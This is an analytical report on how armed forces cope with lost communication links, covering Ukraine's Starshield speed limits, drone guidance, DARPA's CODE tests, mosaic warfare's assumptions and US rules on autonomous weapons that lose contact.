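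Other Ukrainian soldiers described a smaller effect. A drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). These accounts don't contradict the others, because a unit whose drones fly slowly or use ordinary radio would have lost little.

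Russian forces were similarly affected when SpaceX blocked Russian users in February 2026. The loss of contact soon reduced their ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Both armies had built their tactics around live video from long-range drones, and both did worse when it stopped.

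### Who set the limit?

Ukrainian officials said they had received no warning. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the restriction "a planned operation" and said that Ukraine had driven terminals at speed elsewhere in Europe and they had worked normally. If so, the limit depended on location and was not an equipment fault, though the test could not show who had imposed it.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 14 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides any limits on its speed or use. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two US officials and a Western official who said the Defense Department had received a White House message to slow the service. They did not say who had sent it.

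A senior US official denied that President Trump had made any such request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). *RUBIO SAYS NO STARSHIELD* (Pinner, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Ukraine did not have access to Starshield. Part of this dispute may be about names, because Militarnyi describes the Ukrainian equipment as Starlink terminals with Starshield accounts.

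Full speed returned on 24 October. Musk then gave a different explanation, writing "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He said SpaceX had closed a gap that let Ukrainian troops use the civilian service for drone strikes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the government decides the limits, unless he was describing two different restrictions.

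This outage lasted 10 days. Crews needed to know the cause to plan, because they might expect engineers to repair a fault within hours, but a political decision could last for months.

### The limit returns

On 12 November, Zelensky said units had again recorded disruptions over several days. The next day, he said speed restrictions were in place along the whole front line and over occupied territory (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026). SpaceX told the news site Axios that it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue, and that he did not believe it.

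Checks by Ukraine's defence ministry and armed forces found that the Starshield speed limit applied over occupied areas but not over territory Ukraine holds, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026). *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that a senior member of the military said the same on 27 November. A second military source told Myronyshena that some missions had suffered extremely high drone losses and that commanders had cancelled others. Both sources are anonymous, and neither gave numbers. The restriction was still in force over occupied land at the end of November.

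The 161 km/h limit also affects defence. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Russian jet-powered attack drones, which fly at about 400 km/h. An interceptor flying at the limit falls 4 km further behind every minute, so it can only hit a jet drone by getting in front of it. Because of the limit, Ukrainian crews can now intercept these drones only after they cross into Ukrainian-held territory, which leaves less time for a second attempt.

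Zelensky blamed the speed limit for successful Russian attacks on electrical substations. The limit probably contributed, but Russia was also on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. If Ukraine had kept shooting down the same share, 12 times as many would still have got through. The October figures do not show a simple decline, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported better interception rates three days after full speed returned. Crews may have been gaining experience or better equipment at the same time, so comparing the figures before and after 14 October cannot isolate the effect of the link.

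Ukraine has few quick ways to adapt. In October, it was discussing a switch to a much more expensive aircraft service with no speed limit. A major Ukrainian arms maker is reconsidering its reliance on Starlink, but the alternatives have "massive drawbacks" (Altman, 2026, *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*). A second terminal on the same network would not have helped, because the limit applied to both, so a backup link protects a crew only if the same event cannot disable it too.

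### A cable that keeps the pilot steering

Pilots fly most small attack drones at the front by radio rather than satellite, from a few kilometres away. They wear goggles that show video from the drone, which soldiers call first-person view (FPV). Under jamming, the picture breaks up into static or the drone stops responding. Pilots often lose contact and control in the last seconds of an attack, when steering has to be most precise, because the drone has to fly low and the ground blocks the signal.

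One way to avoid radio jamming is to control the drone through an optical fibre instead. The drone unwinds the fibre behind it as it flies, and the fibre carries both commands and video. Russian forces began using such drones on a large scale in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Jamming does not affect the light in the fibre, so the pilot gets a clear picture until impact.

A fibre-optic cable also adds almost no delay. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so it covers 20 km in 0.1 ms, far less than the delay added by the camera and the screen. A fibre-optic drone therefore gives its operator a short, steady delay and plenty of bandwidth, the conditions in which people steer best.

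Fibre-optic cable protects teleoperation from jamming by tying one pilot to one drone for the whole flight, so it does not help one person supervise more machines. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives, and the pilot has to stay within the cable's length of the target. The cable can also snag or break, and a break usually causes immediate and permanent link loss.

### Software that finishes the attack

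The other answer is to let the drone make the final approach by itself, since radio contact is least reliable there. The pilot chooses a target, flies towards it and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link drops. Engineers call this terminal guidance.

Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 300 m from a truck. It needs another 12 s to arrive, and in that time a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 120 m. A drone that held its last course would miss, but one that tracks the truck can follow it.

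The pilot's decision is also 12 s old by the time of impact. Terminal guidance solves the steering problem during link loss, but the pilot cannot correct the software if it loses the truck behind a tree and locks on to a different vehicle, or call off the attack if someone walks up to the truck. Over a slow link, the pilot can still send an order to stop.

### What the hit rates are worth

Watling and Reynolds estimate that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots (*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Royal United Services Institute, 2025). This figure includes failures of every kind, so it does not show how many drones failed because of jamming alone.

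*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives much-quoted success rates of 10–20% for drones under manual control and 70–80% for drones that navigate autonomously. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need between six and seven manual drones for each hit, but only one or two autonomous ones.

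That would be a very large gain, but it is not an experimental result. Bondar drew on interviews, including with people in Ukraine's drone industry, and companies that sell guidance software have an obvious interest in a high figure. The two kinds of drone also may not have faced the same targets, weather and jamming. Some improvement is believable because the software removes a common cause of failure, but it could easily be much smaller in an average unit.

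The way a unit counts its missions can change its reported success rate almost as much as its equipment can. Jajcay (2025), a former volunteer in an FPV team, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that 43% of his team's flights hit their target. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. If both figures are right, the team declined between about 30% and 53% of requests. A manufacturer could make its product look better than a rival's by counting only flights for its own and including declined missions for the rival's, even if both figures were accurate.

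A fair test would be inexpensive by military standards. For each mission, a unit could randomly choose whether to send a drone with terminal guidance or one without, and count every mission from the moment it was requested. A few hundred missions would be enough to detect a difference much smaller than the one Bondar reports. Commanders might reasonably refuse to send what they believe is the worse drone, which is one reason combat data seldom include a control group.

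Selective reporting adds to the problem. Units publish video of their hits, and a commander who wants a satellite service restored has reason to emphasise the harm done by its loss. Records of failures are also often missing. If a drone's video freezes and the drone never returns, the crew may not know whether a lost link, a technical fault or enemy fire caused the loss.

In combat, an opponent looks for the system's weakest point, and a supplier might change the service overnight. Neither Southern's simulation nor the DARPA finals included these conditions. Reports from Ukraine are therefore good evidence of which failures occur and what people try in response, but much weaker evidence of how much each remedy helps.

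### CODE: six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones

Terminal guidance covers a few seconds of one drone's flight. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) aimed to let a group of aircraft under one human commander continue a whole mission with little or no contact. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

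The commander gave the group its objectives and supervised it at first. The testers then degraded or cut the aircraft's communications and blocked their satellite navigation. The aircraft divided the work among themselves, searched for targets and reacted to ones that appeared unexpectedly. According to DARPA, they followed the intent of the commander's plan without live human direction.

Up to six of the aircraft were real and up to 24 were simulated. The air defences were also simulated, and the aircraft were stand-ins for armed ones. The tests showed that the software could run on real aircraft in flight and coordinate them with a larger simulated group. They were weaker evidence that 30 real aircraft could do the same, because a simulated aircraft has only the engine faults, bad pictures and radio problems that its programmers give it.

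DARPA flew real aircraft for CODE but published almost no measurements. Its announcement describes what the aircraft did without giving success rates, error counts or a comparison with a group that had full communications. It also does not report how well the commander understood the situation when contact returned. Southern's study gives detailed results, but they come from simulated missions.

### Drone boats without a signal

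Reuters reported in April 2026 that an outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 had cut contact with about two dozen unmanned US Navy boats during a test off California, and that operations stopped for almost an hour. The report relies mainly on internal Navy documents that Reuters had seen.

Stopping is a reasonable response to a lost link for a boat on a test range, where the main risks are drifting and obstructing other vessels. The report does not show that the boats were unable to continue. Their programmers or the test's safety rules may have required them to stop, and a navy might choose a different setting in wartime.

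This outage was separate from another accident off California, in July 2025, when one drone boat stalled during a Navy test and another ran into it. Reuters linked the Navy's problems with drone boats around that time to software failures and human error, so the collision should not count as evidence about satellite links.

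## Does the evidence support mosaic warfare's assumption about broken links?

Mosaic warfare assumes that an enemy will break communication links. It relies mainly on forces that need those links less, rather than on stronger links. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes how this would work and reports three wargames that compared mosaic forces with conventional ones. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US research institute, published the study, and DARPA, which devised the concept, funded it. Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced the concept in 2017.

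Mosaic warfare would replace some large, expensive units with many smaller ones. For example, a frigate and several unmanned boats could do the work of three destroyers. Commanders could combine the small units in many ways and regroup them during an operation, so the enemy would struggle to predict their next move.

An earlier US concept, network-centric warfare, relied on a senior commander who could see and reach everyone. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to make that impossible. Under their alternative, context-centric C3, commanders direct whichever forces they can currently reach. If jamming splits a large force, software reorganises it into cells, each under a commander who can still reach its units.

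### From an order to a report

Suppose a commander wants to destroy six enemy tanks parked beside a bridge and search a nearby valley for missile launchers. The commander enters both tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength into a computer. In the wargames, the orders also covered priority, timing, location and acceptable risk.

The software then lists the units it can reach, and the commander decides which of them it may use. The software requests a "bid" from each approved unit describing what it could contribute, with details such as its position, speed, condition and equipment. It then simulates different combinations of units and proposes one or more plans. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

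Staff officers send the orders at first, though the software might do so once commanders trust it. The units then act on their own. If they lose contact with one another, each unit uses its sensors and computer models to estimate where the others are and what they are doing. The units report when they finish, when they find that they can't, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force appearing.

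A person therefore makes decisions at the start and may hear nothing more until a unit reports. Clark and colleagues include no separate step for confirming an attack, whereas in Southern's simulation the operator identified every target and confirmed every launch.

### What the process takes for granted

The process depends on five assumptions about links:

- Units need some reliable exchange of information, but not continuous communication.
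- The forces that software can reach when planning begins are a sound basis for the plan.
- Units can carry out their tasks autonomously once they have their orders.
- During an outage, units can predict what the others are doing.
- Reports on completion, or when preset conditions arise, tell the commander enough.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. US forces use many communications standards and lack systems to translate between them, so two units within radio range may be unable to communicate. Commanders may not trust unfamiliar plans proposed by software, especially if it uses machine learning and nobody can easily trace its predictions back to the data. The software would therefore have to provide explanations with its proposals. Units might also move, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander is deciding. Before describing their wargames, Clark and colleagues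 call the benefits of the approach "largely theoretical".

### Did the wargames include link loss?

The three games were set in 2035. In the hardest, US forces attacked a network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A Mosaic team and a Traditional team had forces of roughly equal strength, but only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives. The equipment it lost cost less than a third as much as the equipment the Traditional team lost.

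The games assumed that engineers had already solved the main communications problems. At least one unit in a Mosaic force could periodically receive the commander's directions and send back proposed plans and results. All units could interpret one another's messages, which they passed from neighbour to neighbour, and they could switch to another type of radio signal if the enemy jammed one.

Clark and colleagues write that the games "incorporated the effects" of jamming, but their chapter on the games does not explain how. It gives no outage lengths or message delays, and does not compare the results under better and worse links. The Mosaic team's success therefore shows how the concept might perform if enough messages get through, but not how much link loss it could tolerate.

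The design of the games would also have made short outages hard to see. Each turn represented two to six hours, so a two-minute outage took up less than 2% of a turn. Such an outage could still ruin an attack, but it would affect the score only if the scoring software accounted for it. That software was deterministic, so the same choices always produced the same result. Real outages vary, and the earlier calculation of waiting times showed how much this variation matters.

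The players wanted to know which communications each plan needed. Clark and colleagues agree that a commander would need this information, along with an estimate of which links would be available. The simplified control software could not describe in detail how a proposed force would operate, but players tended to accept its plans without much question. Their acceptance is weak evidence that commanders would, or should, trust a real system during jamming.

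### Occasional contact is enough for some tasks

The first assumption has the best support. A unit that steers itself does not need a person to watch every turn. NASA's rovers worked through queues of orders with a 10 s delay, and delay had little effect on how much ground Southern's simulated aircraft searched.

In the same simulation, however, a 10 s delay on each link reduced the share of hostile targets destroyed by 17 percentage points, because identification, tracking and permission to fire all depended on messages arriving in time. Vehicles with only occasional contact can therefore move and search, but they may not be able to attack moving targets.

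A group of units can improve its chances of contact by sharing links. Suppose each of five drones can reach the commander a third of the time, and the drones can always reach one another. If their outages are independent, at least one drone has contact 87% of the time, because

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 0.87

With ten drones, the figure is 98%. But if one jammer blocks all the drones' links at once, the figure stays at 33%, however many drones there are. Such shared failures are common in war, and the Starshield speed limit was one. The wargames' assumption of periodic contact through at least one unit is reasonable if links fail independently, but much less so if they fail together.

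### How quickly the list of reachable forces goes out of date

Context-centric C3 begins with a list of the units in contact with the commander. The list describes a single moment, so it may be out of date by the time the commander has chosen forces, waited for bids, compared plans and perhaps started again.

Suppose a link works for an average of 60 s and then fails for an average of 120 s, with the lengths of both periods exponentially distributed. If a unit is in contact now, the chance that it will be in contact t seconds later is

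1/3 + 2/3 × e^(−t/40)

The table compares this link with one whose working periods and outages are both 60 times longer.

| Time since the list was made | 1 min of contact, 2 min of outage | 1 h of contact, 2 h of outage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65% | 99% |
| 2 min | 37% | 97% |
| 10 min | 33% | 85% |

Each link is down two-thirds of the time. On the first link, a unit listed as in contact two minutes ago is hardly more likely to be in contact now than a unit chosen at random. If a plan needs five listed units and their links fail independently, the chance of reaching all five is only 11% even when the list is 30 s old. On the second link, the list is still useful after 10 minutes.

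Whether context-centric C3 works therefore depends on how long planning takes compared with a typical period of contact. The Mosaic teams planned faster than the Traditional team, which would help. The software could also favour units with a record of stable contact, or send orders in advance with a common start time so that units do not all have to be reachable at once.

### Units acting alone

Current equipment mostly falls short of the third assumption. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which drift off course or crash without it. It concludes that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that can take a goal and handle everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, although Russia's V2U drone comes closest. A typical attack with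 one first-person-view (FPV) drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, whereas mosaic warfare needs one person to direct many machines.

Units can already do simpler tasks. Clark and colleagues point out that a unit does not need AI to receive orders, carry them out and send occasional updates. That is true of flying to a fixed point, but a drone sent to find a moving tank must be able to recognise it. DARPA's CODE tests suggest that what mosaic warfare assumes is technically achievable, but without published success rates it is unclear how reliably.

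Neither the tests nor the wargames show how long such units could safely go without supervision. A team in the wargames planned a set of actions for each turn of two to six hours. NASA's rover needed a new destination about every three minutes, so it would have needed 40 queued destinations to stay busy through even a two-hour turn. A combat drone would also face an enemy trying to make its orders obsolete.

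Mosaic warfare compensates for unreliable units by sending more of them. If a drone has a 60% chance of destroying its target, the chance that at least one of three drones succeeds is 94%, provided they succeed or fail independently. But drones running the same software may all fail for the same reason, such as camouflage that is new to the software. Sending more drones also raises the risk of hitting the wrong target. If each has a 2% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 6%. Such an attack is no less serious when the drones are cheap, although losing a cheap drone is easier to accept.

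### Predicting what other units are doing

A unit should be able to predict its own side more easily than the enemy, because it knows the plan, the other units' orders and how fast those units can move. Predictive displays work for a similar reason.

The prediction fails when a unit departs from the plan. Suppose each unit has a 10% chance of departing from it during an outage, perhaps because it is damaged or has to avoid a missile. In a group of five, a unit's predictions for the other four will all be right 66% of the time. In a group of 20, its predictions for the other 19 will all be right only 14% of the time. A unit seldom needs information about what every other unit is doing, so planners can limit the problem by making each one depend on only a few neighbours.

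Clark and colleagues write that ride-sharing apps already use this kind of prediction. Their source is a Google patent for an autonomous vehicle that changes its behaviour based on predictions of what other vehicles will do. A car can usually see the vehicles around it and correct a wrong prediction within a second. In the wargames, which covered areas up to 300 nautical miles across, one unit often could not see another.

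A mosaic force confuses the enemy by regrouping and giving units new roles during an operation, but a unit that has lost contact will not receive updates about those changes. It still has an advantage over the enemy because it has the original plan and the rules its software follows. Two units with the same software and information could each predict what the other would decide, but during an outage they detect different events and may reach different conclusions. The bidding system in Southern's simulation had the same weakness.

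Commanders can reduce the danger by giving each unit its own area or altitude until contact returns. This prevents collisions but also rules out some of the regrouping that is supposed to give the force its advantage.

### What silence tells a commander

A unit that reports only when something happens transmits less, so it uses less bandwidth and is harder to detect. But the commander has to interpret the silence between reports, which could mean that the unit is still working, has finished but cannot report, or has been destroyed.

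Suppose a unit should have finished by now, and the commander thinks there is a 90% chance that it did and a 10% chance that the enemy destroyed it first. If the link would have delivered 95% of completion reports by this time, silence raises the chance that the unit was destroyed from 10% to 69%. If the link would have delivered only half of them, silence raises that chance to 18%. The commander therefore learns least from silence when the link is worst, and other information is likely to be scarce then too.

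Preset conditions are also limited because the commander must think of them beforehand and the unit must recognise them when they arise. Scheduled check-ins and occasional full updates on the situation would help, but they require more transmissions.

If several units do report during the same outage, their messages reach the commander together when it ends and create the kind of backlog described earlier. Smaller cells reduce this backlog because each commander has fewer units to answer.

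### The case for giving orders in advance

The evidence on delay supports mosaic warfare's central choice to give machines whole tasks in advance. Sheridan's conditions for doing this are that the surroundings change slowly and the machine is trustworthy. A mosaic force can meet these conditions when it moves supplies, listens for radar or watches a road, but less often in the middle of a battle.

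Armed forces also have long experience of relying on a commander's intent. The US military calls it "mission command" when junior leaders act on their own initiative, including when they lose contact with their superiors. Clark and colleagues worry that junior leaders without a planning staff would make poor decisions or fall back on habits the enemy could predict. They want software to give these leaders the help a staff would.

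One result from the games suggests that delegation is valuable even without that software. In the third game, returning players on the Traditional team let their crewed units work out more of their own tactics, and the gap in the number of actions between the two teams narrowed. But as losses mounted, the players went back to considering tactics in detail, and their fifth turn took so long to plan that they had no time for a sixth. The Mosaic team also had more people, so it is unclear from the games how much of its speed came from the software.

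Unlike a junior officer, however, an unmanned boat that loses contact has only its orders and its programming. A ship's captain in the same position can judge whether attacking an unexpected vessel would still serve the commander's purpose, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

Context-centric C3 partly meets this objection by putting a human commander in each cell, close to the machines. In open air, a radio signal received from 20 km away is 100 times as strong as one from 200 km away, so an enemy needs far more power to jam it. If a fighter pilot directs drones flying nearby, the most important link is short. But the pilot is also in danger, and has to fly an aircraft while supervising the drones.

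### US rules on weapons that lose contact

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its original version, from 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not choose and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected.

The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that clause but keeps much of its effect through definitions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may track those targets and steer itself towards them, so a drone can finish an attack after link loss if a person chose the target first.

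A drone that chose its own targets whenever the link failed would have an autonomous mode. Unless it met one of a few exceptions, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it before its first operational use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 clause required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent them from choosing their own targets during an outage. Under the 2023 text, a weapon designed to choose its own targets during an outage falls into a different category and needs more approval.

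The 2023 text also requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator, so with the link down it must end the attack. Losing contact does not by itself trigger this requirement, so a weapon still within its limits may continue.

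Weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against equipment rather than people are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, which could matter a great deal to a mosaic force. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An operator cannot do that while the link is broken, and the directive does not specify what the weapon must do during that time.

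Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and notes that the newer one still lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce the chance that such failures lead to unintended attacks. But supporters of autonomous weapons are right that the directive is not a ban. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and such weapons matter more as US forces prepare to fight without reliable communications. In another War on the Rocks article, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive cites the jamming of remotely piloted systems in Ukraine as a reason to want AI-enabled weapons.

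A newer text may have replaced the directive's 2023 clauses. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending on 24 July.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and take corrective action, but nobody can do either during link loss. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other machines. Under that definition, mosaic warfare's control software might itself count as a weapon if it began to choose targets and issue attack orders without a person's approval. In the process CSBA describes, however, the commander still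 sets the tasks and picks the plan.

### Six tanks and a missile launcher

In the earlier example, a commander ordered drones to attack six tanks beside a bridge and search the valley for launchers. Suppose the drones lose contact after setting off. The table shows how the 2023 rules would apply to three things they might find, if the drones count as semi-autonomous weapons.

| What the drones find | Has a person selected it? | What they may do |
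|---|---|---|
| The six tanks beside the bridge | Yes | Attack, within the limits of their orders |
| A missile launcher in the valley | No | Record it and wait for contact |
| Six tanks of the same model, 4 km away | Only if they are the same six | Attack only if they can tell that it is the same formation |

The commander might try to avoid the wait by ordering the drones in advance to destroy any launcher they find in the valley. But the Department of Defense does not count a general class of target, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, as a specific target group. The drones would therefore be choosing which objects to attack, which would make them autonomous weapons. A defender of the order could argue that a person exercised judgement by choosing the valley, the time and the type of target, but a critic could answer that the software alone decided whether an object was a launcher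 or a fuel lorry. The 2023 rules could permit such a weapon, but only after senior officials have reviewed it.

With a continuous link, the difference between the tanks and the launcher has little practical effect. A drone that finds the launcher sends a picture, and a person decides in seconds. With the link that works for 60 s and fails for 120 s on average, suppose the launcher stays in the open for only 60 s. The chance that no contact occurs in that time is

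2/3 × e^(−60/120) = 0.40

The drones would therefore lose 40% of such targets before they could contact the operator, and more while the operator decided. If outages averaged 20 minutes and working periods 10 minutes, they would lose 63%. The commander would have to accept losing those targets or let the drones decide on their own, and the pressure to let them decide would grow as the link got worse.

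Mobile launchers were among the main targets in the third wargame. In the last phase, the Mosaic team sent ground troops to find and destroy the remaining launchers, so there were people on the spot who could identify a target. A force that relied on unmanned units for the same job would face this choice every time it found a launcher during an outage.

Approval to attack the tanks does not stay valid indefinitely either, because at 10 m/s they could be anywhere within 6 km of the bridge after 10 minutes. By then, another formation or a column of civilian lorries might be parked where the tanks had been. The commander can attach a time limit and a boundary to the order so that the drones turn back if they arrive too late. If these limits are tight, the drones will miss some attacks that would have been right. With looser limits, the commander relies on the drones to recognise six particular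 tanks that no person has seen since the link failed.
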